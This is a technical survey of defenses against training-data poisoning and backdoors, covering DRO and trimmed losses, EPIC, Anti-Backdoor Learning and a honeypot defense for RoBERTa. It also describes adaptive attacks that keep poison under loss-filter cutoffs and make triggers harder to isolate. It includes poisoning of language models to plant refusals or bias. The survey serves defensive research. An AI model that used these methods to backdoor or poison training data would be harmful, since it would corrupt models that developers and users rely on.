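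The experiments were small. In one, Nietert and colleagues fitted a linear model to at most 100 synthetic examples in ten dimensions, after corrupting 10% of them by multiplying the inputs by 8 and the responses by −64. The method worked well when the defender assumed the true poison fraction or twice that. Such crude poison is an easy test, and the researchers chose it because it makes standard Wasserstein DRO fail.

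Li and colleagues argue that this objective suits outliers in the test data better than outliers in the training data. When r shrinks to zero, it becomes a form of CVaR that ignores the share κ with the *lowest* losses. On the six numbers with κ = 1/6, it drops the 11, keeps the 30 and estimates 13.8, slightly worse than the plain mean. However, their statement of the objective omits the limit on spread. With a tight limit, Q could give the 30 hardly any weight, so the method's protection against distant poison seems to come mainly from knowing how spread out the clean data should be.

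Their own method deals with the poison and the worst case separately. For linear models with weights w and a suitable convex loss, the worst case over input shifts has a simple form:

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{average clean loss} + r\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert$$

where ζ is the greatest slope of the loss. The defender only has to penalise large weights, and doesn't need to emphasise badly fitted examples. The average clean loss is still unknown, so the defender trains with robust estimates of averages, much as Sever does with gradients. The final error is proportional to √κ, even if the attacker inspects the data before replacing a share κ of it, and it doesn't grow with the number of features. This avoids the conflict over rare groups without resolving it, because the penalty prepares the model for small shifts in the inputs but does not give a rare group more weight.

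*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) instead splits the data into blocks, averages the loss within each and takes the median of the averages. A few outliers then distort only a few of the averages. But if each block has 50 examples, a group that makes up 1% of the data is absent from about 60% of blocks, so that group may also have little effect on the median.

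### Preference data for language models

Researchers have also applied DRO to DPO, which trains language models on preference pairs. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) develops two such methods and finds that they help when preferences shift between training and use. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) presents worst-case objectives as a remedy for noisy data too.

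Giving more weight to high-loss examples can increase the harm from swapped preference labels. One common version limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reweighted distribution Q and the original distribution P, which measures how much the weights have changed. The worst-case weights are then proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), where ℓ is an example's loss and λ is smaller when the defender allows larger changes. Swapping the labels of a pair with margin m raises its DPO loss by m, so its weight grows by a factor of exp(m/λ), which is about 20 when m = 3 and λ = 1. If all pairs have this margin and an attacker swaps 5% of them, the swapped pairs receive 51% of the total weight.

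*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong preference labels as a limitation of robust DPO. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats only the labels as uncertain, not the prompts or answers. This should stop the worst case from concentrating on a few pairs, but the method still starts from an estimate of how likely people are to prefer each answer, which an attacker may have corrupted.

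### When poison resembles a rare group

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested what happens when a defender emphasises badly fitted examples, some of which are poison. They mainly used Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one model, repeats each example it misclassifies 50 or 100 times in the training set, and trains a second model on that set. They also tried GEORGE, which looks for small clusters in the model's internal representation and applies DRO to those clusters.

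In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. JTT picked out 95–97% of the rarest group (waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA), but also 98–100% of the poison. The table gives attack success in percent. In the last column, the researchers removed the poison from the emphasised examples but left it in the training set. The subpopulation attack uses wrong labels to reduce accuracy on one group, and its success is the relative fall in that accuracy.

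| Data and method | Attack | Poison emphasised | Poison not emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, JTT | Backdoor | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Waterbirds, JTT | Subpopulation | 31.4 | 0.8 |
| Waterbirds, JTT | Gradient matching | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| CelebA, JTT | Backdoor | 97.7 | 0.3 |
| Waterbirds, GEORGE | Backdoor | 15.8 | 0.4 |

The evidence for gradient matching is weak because the difference amounts to one target in one run, out of five targets and three runs. The backdoor results are much clearer. Even without any knowledge of the groups, an attacker who poisoned one of CelebA's two classes got the backdoor to work more than 90% of the time.

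JTT improves accuracy on minority groups, so a defender can't simply drop it. In a subpopulation attack on CelebA with 1% poison, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 45.0% to 77.9%, but attack success also rose from 0.1% to 14.1%. With 2% poison, worst-group accuracy was only 48.2% and attack success was 46.8%.

Removing suspicious examples has the opposite effect. EPIC, which discards images with isolated gradients, removed examples from the rarest group at about the same rate as poisoned ones. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with EPIC and 54.8% when the researchers prevented it from removing minority examples. Overall accuracy was 94% either way, so a defender who checked only that figure would have missed the harm.

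The harm was even greater in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model by sending in updates. Dropping the two highest and two lowest updates to each model parameter reduced overall accuracy by 10.6 points and worst-group accuracy by 45.7 points.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tried using EPIC to decide which examples JTT shouldn't repeat. To get attack success below 1%, they had to give up more than 35 points of worst-group accuracy. If they had known exactly which examples were poison, they could have had attack success below 1% and worst-group accuracy above 80%.

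They support this with what they call an impossibility result. Suppose an attacker copies examples from the group that the model fits best and flips their labels. If the model gives the correct labels an average probability of 0.95, it gives the flipped ones 0.05. A rare group whose correct labels get 0.3 then has a lower loss than the poison. If probabilities vary little within each group, any rule that emphasises high losses will prioritise the poison over the rare group.

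This is less discouraging for DORO than for JTT, because DORO's first step would drop these examples. But an attacker who expects DORO could choose poison that the model fits somewhat better, so that its loss falls in the range DORO emphasises.

### Information that can separate them

The same difficulty affects any method that relies only on the training data, whether or not it uses loss. Suppose that 1% of the records in a medical dataset contain a rare marker and are labeled "healthy", while otherwise similar records are labeled "ill". The marker could be a protective gene or a backdoor trigger. If the dataset is identical in both cases, any training procedure will treat the marker the same way in both and be wrong in one, so the defender needs information from outside the data to distinguish them.

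A bound on the poison fraction helps protect groups larger than that bound. If the attacker controls at most 0.5% of the data, a group that makes up 5% can't consist entirely of poison, and dropping the worst 0.5% can't remove all of it. A group that makes up 0.3% could be all poison, or could be dropped entirely. For outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, Nietert and colleagues show that to match the best guarantee, the defender must know roughly how far the clean data may have shifted, and either the poison fraction or the spread of the clean data. Upper bounds on all three are enough for a weaker guarantee.

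Group labels let the defender compare rare examples with one another instead of with the majority. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) searches for outliers separately within each group and class, again using the direction in which the data vary most. But group labels may not be enough. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that many methods for protecting rare groups can do much worse when training labels are wrong, whether or not the defender has group labels.

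A small trusted sample is more useful, if it includes the rare groups. Jo and colleagues build a reference set from validation examples with correct class and group labels, and give more weight to training examples that resemble the reference examples of their class. A mislabelled image gets little weight because it looks unlike the trusted images with the same label. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a trusted set to choose weights. Its method gave mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero, and gave most correctly labelled minority examples more weight than majority examples.

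Collecting such a sample may be difficult. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues note that existing defenses use trusted sets of 10 to 1,000 examples, usually drawn in the same proportions as the training data. A set of 100 would then contain about one example from a group that makes up 1% of the data.

Changes in an example's loss during training may also help distinguish mislabelled examples from rare ones. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that emphasising high-loss examples still worked better than emphasising random ones when 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong. The paper's explanation is that the loss on randomly mislabelled examples is erratic, while the loss on rare groups stays high. This difference might separate rare groups from accidental labelling errors, but an attacker can make false labels as consistent as those of any honest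 group.

All these tests used trusted samples against wrong labels. Clean-label poison is harder to counter, because an image with a faint perturbation may still closely resemble the trusted images of its class. A method that weights examples by resemblance might then not reduce its influence much.

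## How do attackers make poison that loss-based defenses keep?

An attacker who knows how a defense scores training examples can search for the most damaging poison that scores below the cutoff and stays within the poison fraction and perturbation budget. Such searches have beaten loss filters on spam and film reviews. Clean-label poison doesn't need this search because its labels are correct and its loss is ordinary. Defenses that examine gradients instead of losses work well against existing poison but remain untested against an attacker who expects them.

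### Staying under the cutoff

If the attacker adds two more 11s to the earlier numbers 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the plain mean becomes 10.29. The 9 has the largest squared error, 1.65, followed by the three 11s at 0.51 each. A defender who trims two points drops the honest 9 and one of the 11s, and the mean of the rest is 10.4. Trimming again from the new estimate changes nothing. The defender ends up further from 10 than with no defense, and a better way of scoring points wouldn't help, because the poisoned 11s are identical to the genuine one.

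The attacker can do better by moving the poisons closer to the cutoff. With two poisons at 12.3, the 9 still has the largest error, and the trimmed estimate is 10.66. At 12.4, both poisons are slightly further from the mean than the 9 is, so the defender drops them and gets exactly 10. The most damaging poison therefore lies just inside the limit, where a slight overshoot would get both poisons dropped.

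The limit partly protects the defender, since two poisons at 30 would have moved the plain mean to 15.71. An attacker who stays under the cutoff can do little damage to an estimate of one number, but may be able to do much more to a classifier with thousands of features.

### Three attacks on data filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, carried out this kind of search against linear SVMs. If D_c is the clean data, D_p the poison, s the defender's score and τ the cutoff, the attacker solves

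$$\max_{D_p} \; L_{test}(\hat\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p) \quad \text{and} \quad s(x,y) < \tau \;\text{ for all } (x,y)\in D_p$$

This formula assumes the defender keeps all the clean data, so it leaves out the extra damage done when a filter discards clean examples such as the 9.

The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data and choose both its inputs and its labels. The defender removed the 5% of each class with the highest scores and trained on the rest. Koh and colleagues tested five scores:

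- The distance from the centre of the example's class.
- The same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres.
- The loss under a model fitted to all the data, which amounts to a single round of trimming.
- The part of the example that lies outside the main directions in which the data vary.
- The distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

They counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error substantially whichever filter the defender used.

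Attackers can defeat several of these filters by clustering the poison. Examples in a tight group are close to their nearest neighbours, however far the group is from everything else. Clustering also tends to lower the loss, because a model that fits one member of the group fits them all. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering needn't weaken an attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression if the filter's limits are fixed and any mixture of two acceptable inputs of the same class is also acceptable. Under those conditions, copies of just two examples, one per class, can produce any model that the attacker could produce with other poison inside the limits. Adding a little random noise to the copies stops the defender from deleting them as duplicates.

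Filters based on class centres resist clustered poison, but a small amount of poison hardly moves the centres. The attacker can therefore use the clean data to work out the region the filters accept and keep the poison inside it.

The loss filter is more awkward, because an example's loss depends on the model that the defender will learn, which the poison is meant to change. If the attacker insists on a low loss under the current model at every step, the poison can't move that model far. Two of the attacks avoid this by choosing the final model first. The attacker picks decoy parameters θ_decoy, which make many errors on test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, the ideal poison satisfies

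$$\sum_{D_c} \nabla\ell(\theta_{decoy};x,y) + \sum_{D_p} \nabla\ell(\theta_{decoy};x,y) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell(\theta_{decoy};x,y) \le \tau \;\text{ on } D_p$$

The equation makes training settle at the decoy because the gradients cancel there, as in the regression attack that motivated Sever. The inequality keeps the poison's loss low at that point.

The three attacks approach the problem in different ways:

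- The influence attack estimates how the test error would respond to small changes in the poison, moves the poison accordingly and returns it to the permitted region after each step. It has no decoy and relies on clustering to keep the loss low.
- The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, comes as close as it can to satisfying the equation above.
- The min-max attack repeatedly adds the permitted example that the current model fits worst, as long as the decoy fits it well.

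The table shows test error in percent with 3% poison. Each figure is for whichever filter worked best against that attack.

| Attack | Enron spam | IMDB film reviews | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 11.9 | – |
| Influence | 18.3 | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5 | 27.8 | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7 | 29.2 | 28 minutes |

The decoy made a large difference. Without it, the min-max attack produced high-loss poison, and the loss filter held the error on Enron to 10.0%. A defender who tested only that version would have thought the filter fairly effective. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters.

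The attacks didn't work on every dataset. The influence attack had no appreciable effect on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, and it raised the error on pictures of dogs and fish only from 1% to 8%. Earlier work had shown that, at these poison fractions, no attack can do much damage on either dataset if the defender uses both filters based on class centres. Filters can therefore be enough to prevent serious damage, probably when the classes are well separated.

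### What the attacker had to know

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the details of the training procedure. The attacker didn't need to know which of the five filters the defender would choose, because the poison was designed to pass all of them. The poison wasn't clean-label. A person might have noticed wrong labels, or word counts that no real message could have, but the study assumed there was too much data for anyone to read.

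The researchers changed the defender's training without telling the attacker. In one test, the defender made a single pass through the data instead of training to the optimum. In another, the defender used logistic loss when the attacker expected the SVM's hinge loss. The attacks still worked against the other four filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. As with the poison at 12.4, a small error in the attacker's prediction of the final model pushed poisoned examples over the cutoff.

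This gives a defender some reason to keep training details secret, but an attacker can respond by aiming for a lower loss than the filter requires, as Koh and colleagues recommend. Their min-max attack, which used a fixed and fairly cautious loss limit, was the most robust when they varied the defender's settings.

Stronger regularization, meaning a larger penalty on large weights, generally made the damage worse when the defense filtered examples by distance from the class centre, even though it limits the effect of any one example. Koh and colleagues suggest that a heavily penalised model can't fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well. Stronger regularization sometimes helped the loss filter catch more poison, but overall these attacks don't seem to depend on overfitting.

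### Why clean-label poison has an ordinary loss

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "clean-label", argued that clean-label attacks defeat defenses that judge training examples by their effect on performance. A correctly labelled picture of a dog with changes too faint for a person to notice is still mostly useful for training.

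Examples with the same loss can also do different amounts of harm. The harm depends on the direction of an example's gradient, which can have millions of components, while a trimmed loss uses only a single number per example. If a model gives two pictures of dogs a 0.7 probability of being dogs, both have a loss of 0.36, but training on one may push the target towards the wrong class while training on the other doesn't. Gradient matching adjusts the gradient's direction, and its objective 𝓑 has no term that makes the loss unusual.

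A poisoned image's loss is somewhat related to the harm it does. Its gradient shrinks as the model fits it better, so it has to affect training while the model still fits it imperfectly. But the model also fits many clean images imperfectly at that point. In a typical attack on CIFAR-10, only 500 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned, so a defender who drops every image with a moderate loss will remove mostly clean ones.

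*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* tested two filtering rules on data poisoned with gradient matching, each at several thresholds. One rule repeatedly dropped the examples with the highest loss, and the other repeatedly dropped those in which the model had the least confidence. Both removed many clean images but failed to eliminate the poison responsible for the attack. At different points in training, that poison lay among images of its own class, among images of the target's class or on the boundary between the two classes.

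Geiping and colleagues found something similar when they measured distances in a poisoned network's internal representation. Poisoned images were spread around the centre of their class much as clean images were, and filters did little better than random guessing at finding them. This held even when 4% of the training images were poisoned and the perturbation budget was 16.

There seems to be no published test of a noise-robust loss against gradient matching, so the doubts about GCE rest on its formula alone.

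*HINT* (2023), a paper on another defense that perturbs training data, reports that the friendly-noise defense starts from the observation that each effective poison causes a local increase in the training loss. This increase is relative to slightly different versions of the same picture, so the loss can still be ordinary compared with the losses of other pictures, which is the comparison that trimming makes. This would explain why random noise can disrupt poison that trimming misses.

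### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

EPIC, the defense proposed in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, also discards training examples but chooses them by their gradients. It relies on the finding that a few poisoned images can be enough for an attack to succeed. The researchers tried different combinations drawn from 500 gradient matching poisons and looked for the smallest set that worked. When the victim trained a network from scratch, this set contained about 40 images, or 8% of the poisons. In transfer learning, about 90% of the poisons were effective.

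Their explanation is that, for most images, faint changes can't reproduce the target's gradient across all the parameters of a deep network. Matching it in the last layer alone, as in transfer learning, is much easier. The ineffective poisons end up with similar gradients and stay in large groups, while the effective ones move apart.

After a warm-up period, EPIC picks representatives, or medoids, for each class. These are the set S of k images that minimises

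$$\sum_{i} \; \min_{j \in S} \; \lVert \nabla\ell_i(\theta) - \nabla\ell_j(\theta)\rVert$$

EPIC then drops the representatives that have no other images assigned to them. An exact search for representatives would take too long, so EPIC adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces the sum most. It also uses only the gradient at the input to the last layer, which takes little more computation than the loss.

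The representatives make up 10% to 30% of the data. Raising this share removes more images and requires a longer warm-up, which ranges from 10 to 30 epochs. In a run of 200 epochs, most of the effective poisons were isolated by epoch 10 and most of the rest by epoch 20. Clean images formed larger groups as training went on.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Training from scratch lasted 200 epochs, and all figures are percentages.

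| Attack | How the victim trains | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45 → 1 | 94.95 → 90.26 |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor | From scratch | 78.54 → 11.55 | 94.42 → 88.28 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 86 → 1 | 94.69 → 94.80 |
| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 40 → 0 | 94.68 → 94.81 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80 → 0 | 92.24 → 92.38 |

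The main result is well supported, since the gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope transfer results cover 100 attacks each and the others cover 20. It also clearly improves on dropping high-loss examples from the same kind of data.

The finding that EPIC does not reduce accuracy in transfer learning depends on an unusual setup. The victim trained the last layer on all of CIFAR-10, the same images already used to train the rest of the network. De Gaspari and colleagues instead gave the victim 500 separate images, 50 per class, of which 14% were poisoned. EPIC still stopped every attack, but with gradient matching poison, accuracy fell from 89.45% to between 70% and 73% at its milder settings and to 33% or lower at the strictest. With so few images, dropping isolated ones every epoch probably leaves too little to learn from. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that EPIC also tends to remove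 rare groups.

De Gaspari and colleagues propose a different filter for transfer learning. It summarises how each image activates the layers of the pretrained network, and removes the image if that summary is closer to another class's average than to its own class's average. On the same 500 images, the filter cut the success of gradient matching to 3.33% and kept accuracy at 89.39%. The filter needs a good pretrained network, so it can't yet protect a model trained from scratch.

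### The guarantee and the missing attacker

EPIC comes with a theorem, but the theorem is about how well the model trains, not about whether the attack fails. It assumes that the squared length of the loss gradient is always at least 2μ times the loss, so that training can't get stuck at a flat point with a high loss. Suppose that dropping examples changes the gradient by at most ρ, and that ∇_max is the largest gradient length. After t steps of size η, the loss is at most

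$$(1-\eta\mu)^t L(\theta_0) + \frac{2\rho\,\nabla_{max} - \rho^2}{2\mu}$$

The first term shrinks with each step and the second remains. If EPIC changes the gradient only slightly, training goes almost as well as it would on the full dataset. But the full dataset includes the poison, and a model can have a low average loss and still misclassify the target.

The EPIC paper assumes an attacker who knows the defense, but it doesn't test such an attack. Its gradient matching experiments used poisoned datasets that the attack's creators had already published, none of which took EPIC into account. An informed attacker would need effective poison that forms groups. The paper says that making such poison would take a prohibitive amount of computation and might weaken the attack, and it leaves open whether a better choice of starting images could produce groups.

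Koh and colleagues used the same idea, clustered poison, to beat nearest-neighbour filters. Their success doesn't automatically carry over, because they attacked linear models and could choose their inputs freely. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports that, in a deep network, starting from similar images doesn't make effective poisons cluster. No later paper appears to have tested this with an attack built to beat EPIC.

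### Low-loss poison for language models

Poison for language models can have an unusually low loss even when its labels are wrong. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* measured this in models trained for two epochs on poisoned data, the point at which Wan and colleagues had found loss filtering useful. If a filter works, a randomly chosen poisoned example should usually have a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one. This happened 2.9% of the time in a multiple-choice task and almost never in sentiment and refusal tasks, whereas random scores would give 50%. A defender who dropped the highest-loss examples would therefore have removed almost only clean data.

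The poisoned examples in each task all trained the model to give one simple response, such as the label "negative" or a refusal. That may be why the models learned them so quickly, as a linear model fits a whole cluster at once. A defender could instead try treating low-loss examples as suspect.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* reports a test in which loss barely distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones. The attacker supplied 1% of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and these taught the model to refuse requests about a chosen topic. After six epochs, removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. The paper attributes this to the model's existing ability to refuse. But Wan and colleagues got nearly the same result at six epochs with ordinary mislabelled examples, so measuring loss early in training would test that explanation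 better.

A defender can also compute the loss with a separate model that has never seen the poison, usually as perplexity, which rises with the average loss per word fragment. This avoids the problem of timing but finds only text that is odd in itself. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the biased answers an attacker added to instruction data had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the benign answers, so a filter that removed improbable text would have favoured the poison.

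Other outlier scores also struggle to detect poison that is competent, relevant text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones in a set of maths problems and had each anomaly detector flag the most suspicious 2%. Most detector configurations found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of poison found with the share of flags that were correct.

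Poison made by gradient matching may be easier to detect in text than in images, because an attacker can't change a word by an imperceptible amount. *Winter Soldier* did not try to disguise its pretraining poison, and an off-the-shelf classifier rated all of it low quality. That result may not hold for an attacker who also requires the text to read well.

Some defenses for language models also use gradients. *GradSentry* (2026) scores each fine-tuning example by its gradient's spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly the gradient spreads over its main directions. On several unpoisoned question-answering datasets, it kept more than 99% of the examples. Clustering methods, by contrast, may label some examples abnormal even when all the data are clean.

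## Can a defender distrust the examples a model learns fastest?

Trimmed losses drop the examples that a model fits worst. Some backdoor defenses instead distrust the examples it fits fastest, because an image model trained from scratch often learns a trigger before it learns to recognise objects. The defender can make the model unlearn the examples with the lowest early loss, or let a small extra network learn them and then discard that network. Both approaches have cut the success rate of many standard attacks to below 10% with little loss of accuracy. They depend on the model learning the trigger first, which an attacker can sometimes prevent by making the backdoor more complicated.

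### Why models learn triggers early

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images. With every attack, the loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. With six of the nine, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell sooner when the attack was more effective or the poison fraction was larger.

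A trigger is an easy shortcut for a model to learn because the same pattern always comes with the same label, whereas pictures of dogs vary a great deal. Li and colleagues consider this ease of learning a basic weakness of backdoors, since a trigger that is hard to learn needs much more poisoned data to work.

Deleting the lowest-loss examples after a few epochs isn't enough. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. If the defender waits until after about epoch 20, many clean images have a low loss too.

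### Isolating and unlearning

Anti-Backdoor Learning keeps the two kinds of example apart for longer, and then uses the few it has identified to undo the backdoor. In the main experiments, training lasted 100 epochs:

1. For 20 epochs, the defender multiplies each example's loss ℓ by the sign of ℓ − γ, with γ = 0.5. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above 0.5, and raises it again when it falls below.
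2. The defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For 60 epochs, the defender trains normally on all the data to recover accuracy. The model can learn the backdoor during this stage.
4. For the last 20 epochs, the defender minimises the loss on the remaining examples while raising it on the isolated ones, a step called gradient ascent.

The objectives for the first and last stages are

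$$\text{isolate:}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i \qquad\quad \text{unlearn:}\;\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\ell_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\ell_i$$

where I is the isolated set and R is the rest. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the label a probability of 61%. The floor keeps clean examples from settling much below that level, while the loss on poisoned examples falls so quickly that they slip past it. When Li and colleagues tested a patch trigger without the floor, only 26% of the isolated CIFAR-10 images were poisoned. With the floor, all of them were.

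Isolating 1% of the data is enough even when the attacker has poisoned 10%, because the formula averages the isolated and remaining images separately. In CIFAR-10, the defender isolates 500 images and leaves 4,500 poisoned ones among the other 49,500. The isolated images have a total weight of 1, while the poisoned images left in R have a total weight of about 0.09. If the two groups have similar gradients, unlearning easily outweighs relearning.

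Deleting the isolated images worked less well than gradient ascent. When the defender deleted the 500 isolated images, 1% of the data, and retrained from scratch, the patch attack still succeeded every time. Deleting 20% of the data before retraining reduced the attack's success rate to 11.21%, compared with 3.04% for gradient ascent on just 1%.

### Results by attack

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, in percent.

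| Attack | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 100 | 3.0 | 86.1 |
| Trojan (watermark) | 100 | 3.8 | 87.5 |
| Blend (faint pattern over the whole image) | 100 | 16.2 | 84.1 |
| Dynamic (a different trigger on each image) | 100 | 18.5 | 85.3 |
| SIG (faint waves, clean-label) | 99.5 | 0.1 | 88.3 |
| CL (patch and adversarial noise, clean-label) | 99.8 | 0 | 89.0 |
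| Feature collision | 88.5 | 0.1 | 82.4 |
| DFST (image style) | 99.8 | 5.3 | 79.8 |
| Latent backdoor | 99.1 | 0.1 | 80.5 |
| Composite (mixed features of ordinary objects) | 90.6 | 29.8 | 84.7 |

The defense almost eliminated the two clean-label backdoors, which a trimmed loss would probably miss. It was weakest against triggers that vary or resemble natural features. The Blend attack also still succeeded over 20% of the time on traffic signs and on a subset of ImageNet.

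The defended model was more accurate than the undefended one for only five of the ten attacks. Even that comparison favours the defense, because Li and colleagues used data augmentation to train the defended models but not the undefended ones.

With 50% poison, the defense still held the success rates of four of these attacks to between 5% and 27%. With 70%, it failed against Blend and Dynamic, which succeeded 62% and 69% of the time. It did better with 1% poison than with 10%, so an attacker gains nothing by using less of the same poison. None of the ten attacks used gradient matching. Gradient-matching poison has no shared trigger and an ordinary loss, so it may not appear at either end of the ranking.

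### When isolation picks clean examples

The defender isolates 1% of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned. If the data are clean, gradient ascent teaches the model to get its easiest examples wrong. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 89.12% to 88.41%. But *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops, from 91.19% to 70.35%, and from 99.33% to 83.90% on traffic signs.

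The learning rate may explain the difference. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, found that the published code set the rate too high in the unlearning stage, which badly damaged accuracy on clean data. They reduced it to 0.0001, the value given in the original paper. A defender who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned would have to choose the right rate without seeing any attack.

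Isolation can also miss poison that is present. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained only the last layers of a traffic-sign classifier on top of a clean, pretrained image network. The model learned the poison no faster than the clean data. For a patch trigger, none of the 392 isolated images (1% of the data) were poisoned. Unlearning them reduced accuracy from 77.51% to 46.70%, and the attack still succeeded 64.92% of the time. When 10% of the data was isolated, 36 of the 3,920 isolated images were poisoned, and accuracy fell to 27.90%.

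How well this defense works also depends on how the model is trained. In contrastive learning, a network learns without labels by giving similar representations to different versions of the same image. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that isolating 1% of the data caught 92.8% of the poisoned examples in ordinary supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive learning.

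*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) argues that a single round of isolation regularly mistakes clean examples for poison, so it refines the isolated set over several rounds. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, this method had 85.92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, much better than Anti-Backdoor Learning but five points below undefended training.

### A honeypot in the lower layers

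Pretrained language models often learn their task before the trigger, so ranking examples by the model's own loss is a poor way to find poison. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested Anti-Backdoor Learning on RoBERTa in *Setting the Trap*. In every setting they tried, at most 15.6% of the examples the method isolated were poisoned. After unlearning, word and sentence triggers still worked 67% to 91% of the time.

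Their own defense looks for the shortcut in the model's lower layers instead. They froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. Classifiers on the lowest layers quickly learned to recognise poisoned film reviews but were poor at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Lower layers mainly represent words and phrases, which is enough to spot most triggers, while sentiment depends on meaning that only higher layers represent.

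The defender therefore attaches a small classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer. It has one transformer layer and an output layer, and it trains with generalized cross-entropy at q = 0.5. This loss usually protects against wrong labels, but here it gives more weight to the examples the honeypot already fits well, which are mostly poisoned. The loss keeps 95% of the cross-entropy gradient when the label probability is 0.9 and 10% when it is 0.01.

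After one epoch of warm-up for the honeypot, the defender trains the main model and gives each example a score:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{honeypot's loss on } x}{\text{main model's average loss over the last 100 steps}}$$

The main model skips any example with a score below 0.1. If the main model's average loss is 0.5, for example, it skips the examples on which the honeypot's loss is below 0.05, so the honeypot gives the label a probability above 95%. As the main model improves, the honeypot has to be more confident before the main model skips an example. The defender discards the honeypot after training.

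The table shows attack success in percent for RoBERTa-base. Without a defense, every attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

| Trigger | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Offensive tweets (OLID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless word | 6.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 7.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Biblical style | 20.9 | 19.4 | 29.2 |
| Sentence structure | 22.9 | 22.7 | 28.4 |

Accuracy fell by about two points at most. Some of the attacks that still succeeded must be ordinary errors, since the models also misclassify 6% to 8% of clean film reviews and about 17% of clean tweets. The gap between the first two triggers and the others is too large for ordinary errors alone to explain, though rewriting a text may also make it harder to classify. Onion, the filter that deletes improbable words, barely reduced the success of the style and structure attacks on SST-2.

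A defender who tuned the threshold on clean data would have little reason to choose 0.1. Lowering it to 0.05 raised the word trigger's success on SST-2 from about 7% to 34.57%, but clean accuracy barely changed, falling from 93.71% to 93.57%. Clean accuracy also doesn't reveal when the warm-up is too short. With 200 steps on SST-2, the attack still succeeded every time, and accuracy was slightly higher than with a warm-up long enough to stop it.

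### Making the trigger harder to learn

Li and colleagues left adaptive attacks on their defense to future work, saying it wasn't clear how an attacker could keep the loss on poison high without controlling the training procedure. Wang and colleagues found a simple way, which is to use one trigger with several target classes and choose the target by the image's true class. With two targets, the trigger might turn airplanes and ships into dogs, and cats and frogs into trucks. The model can't learn this rule until it can recognise the objects, so the backdoor is no longer a shortcut. With ten target classes, the early loss was higher on the poison than on clean data. Trimming might catch such poison, but the defender would need to know which kind of attack to expect.

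The attacker also uses a surrogate network to choose the targets. It groups similar classes together and gives each group a target that looks very different, which makes the rule easier to learn. The surrogate doesn't need the same architecture as the victim's model.

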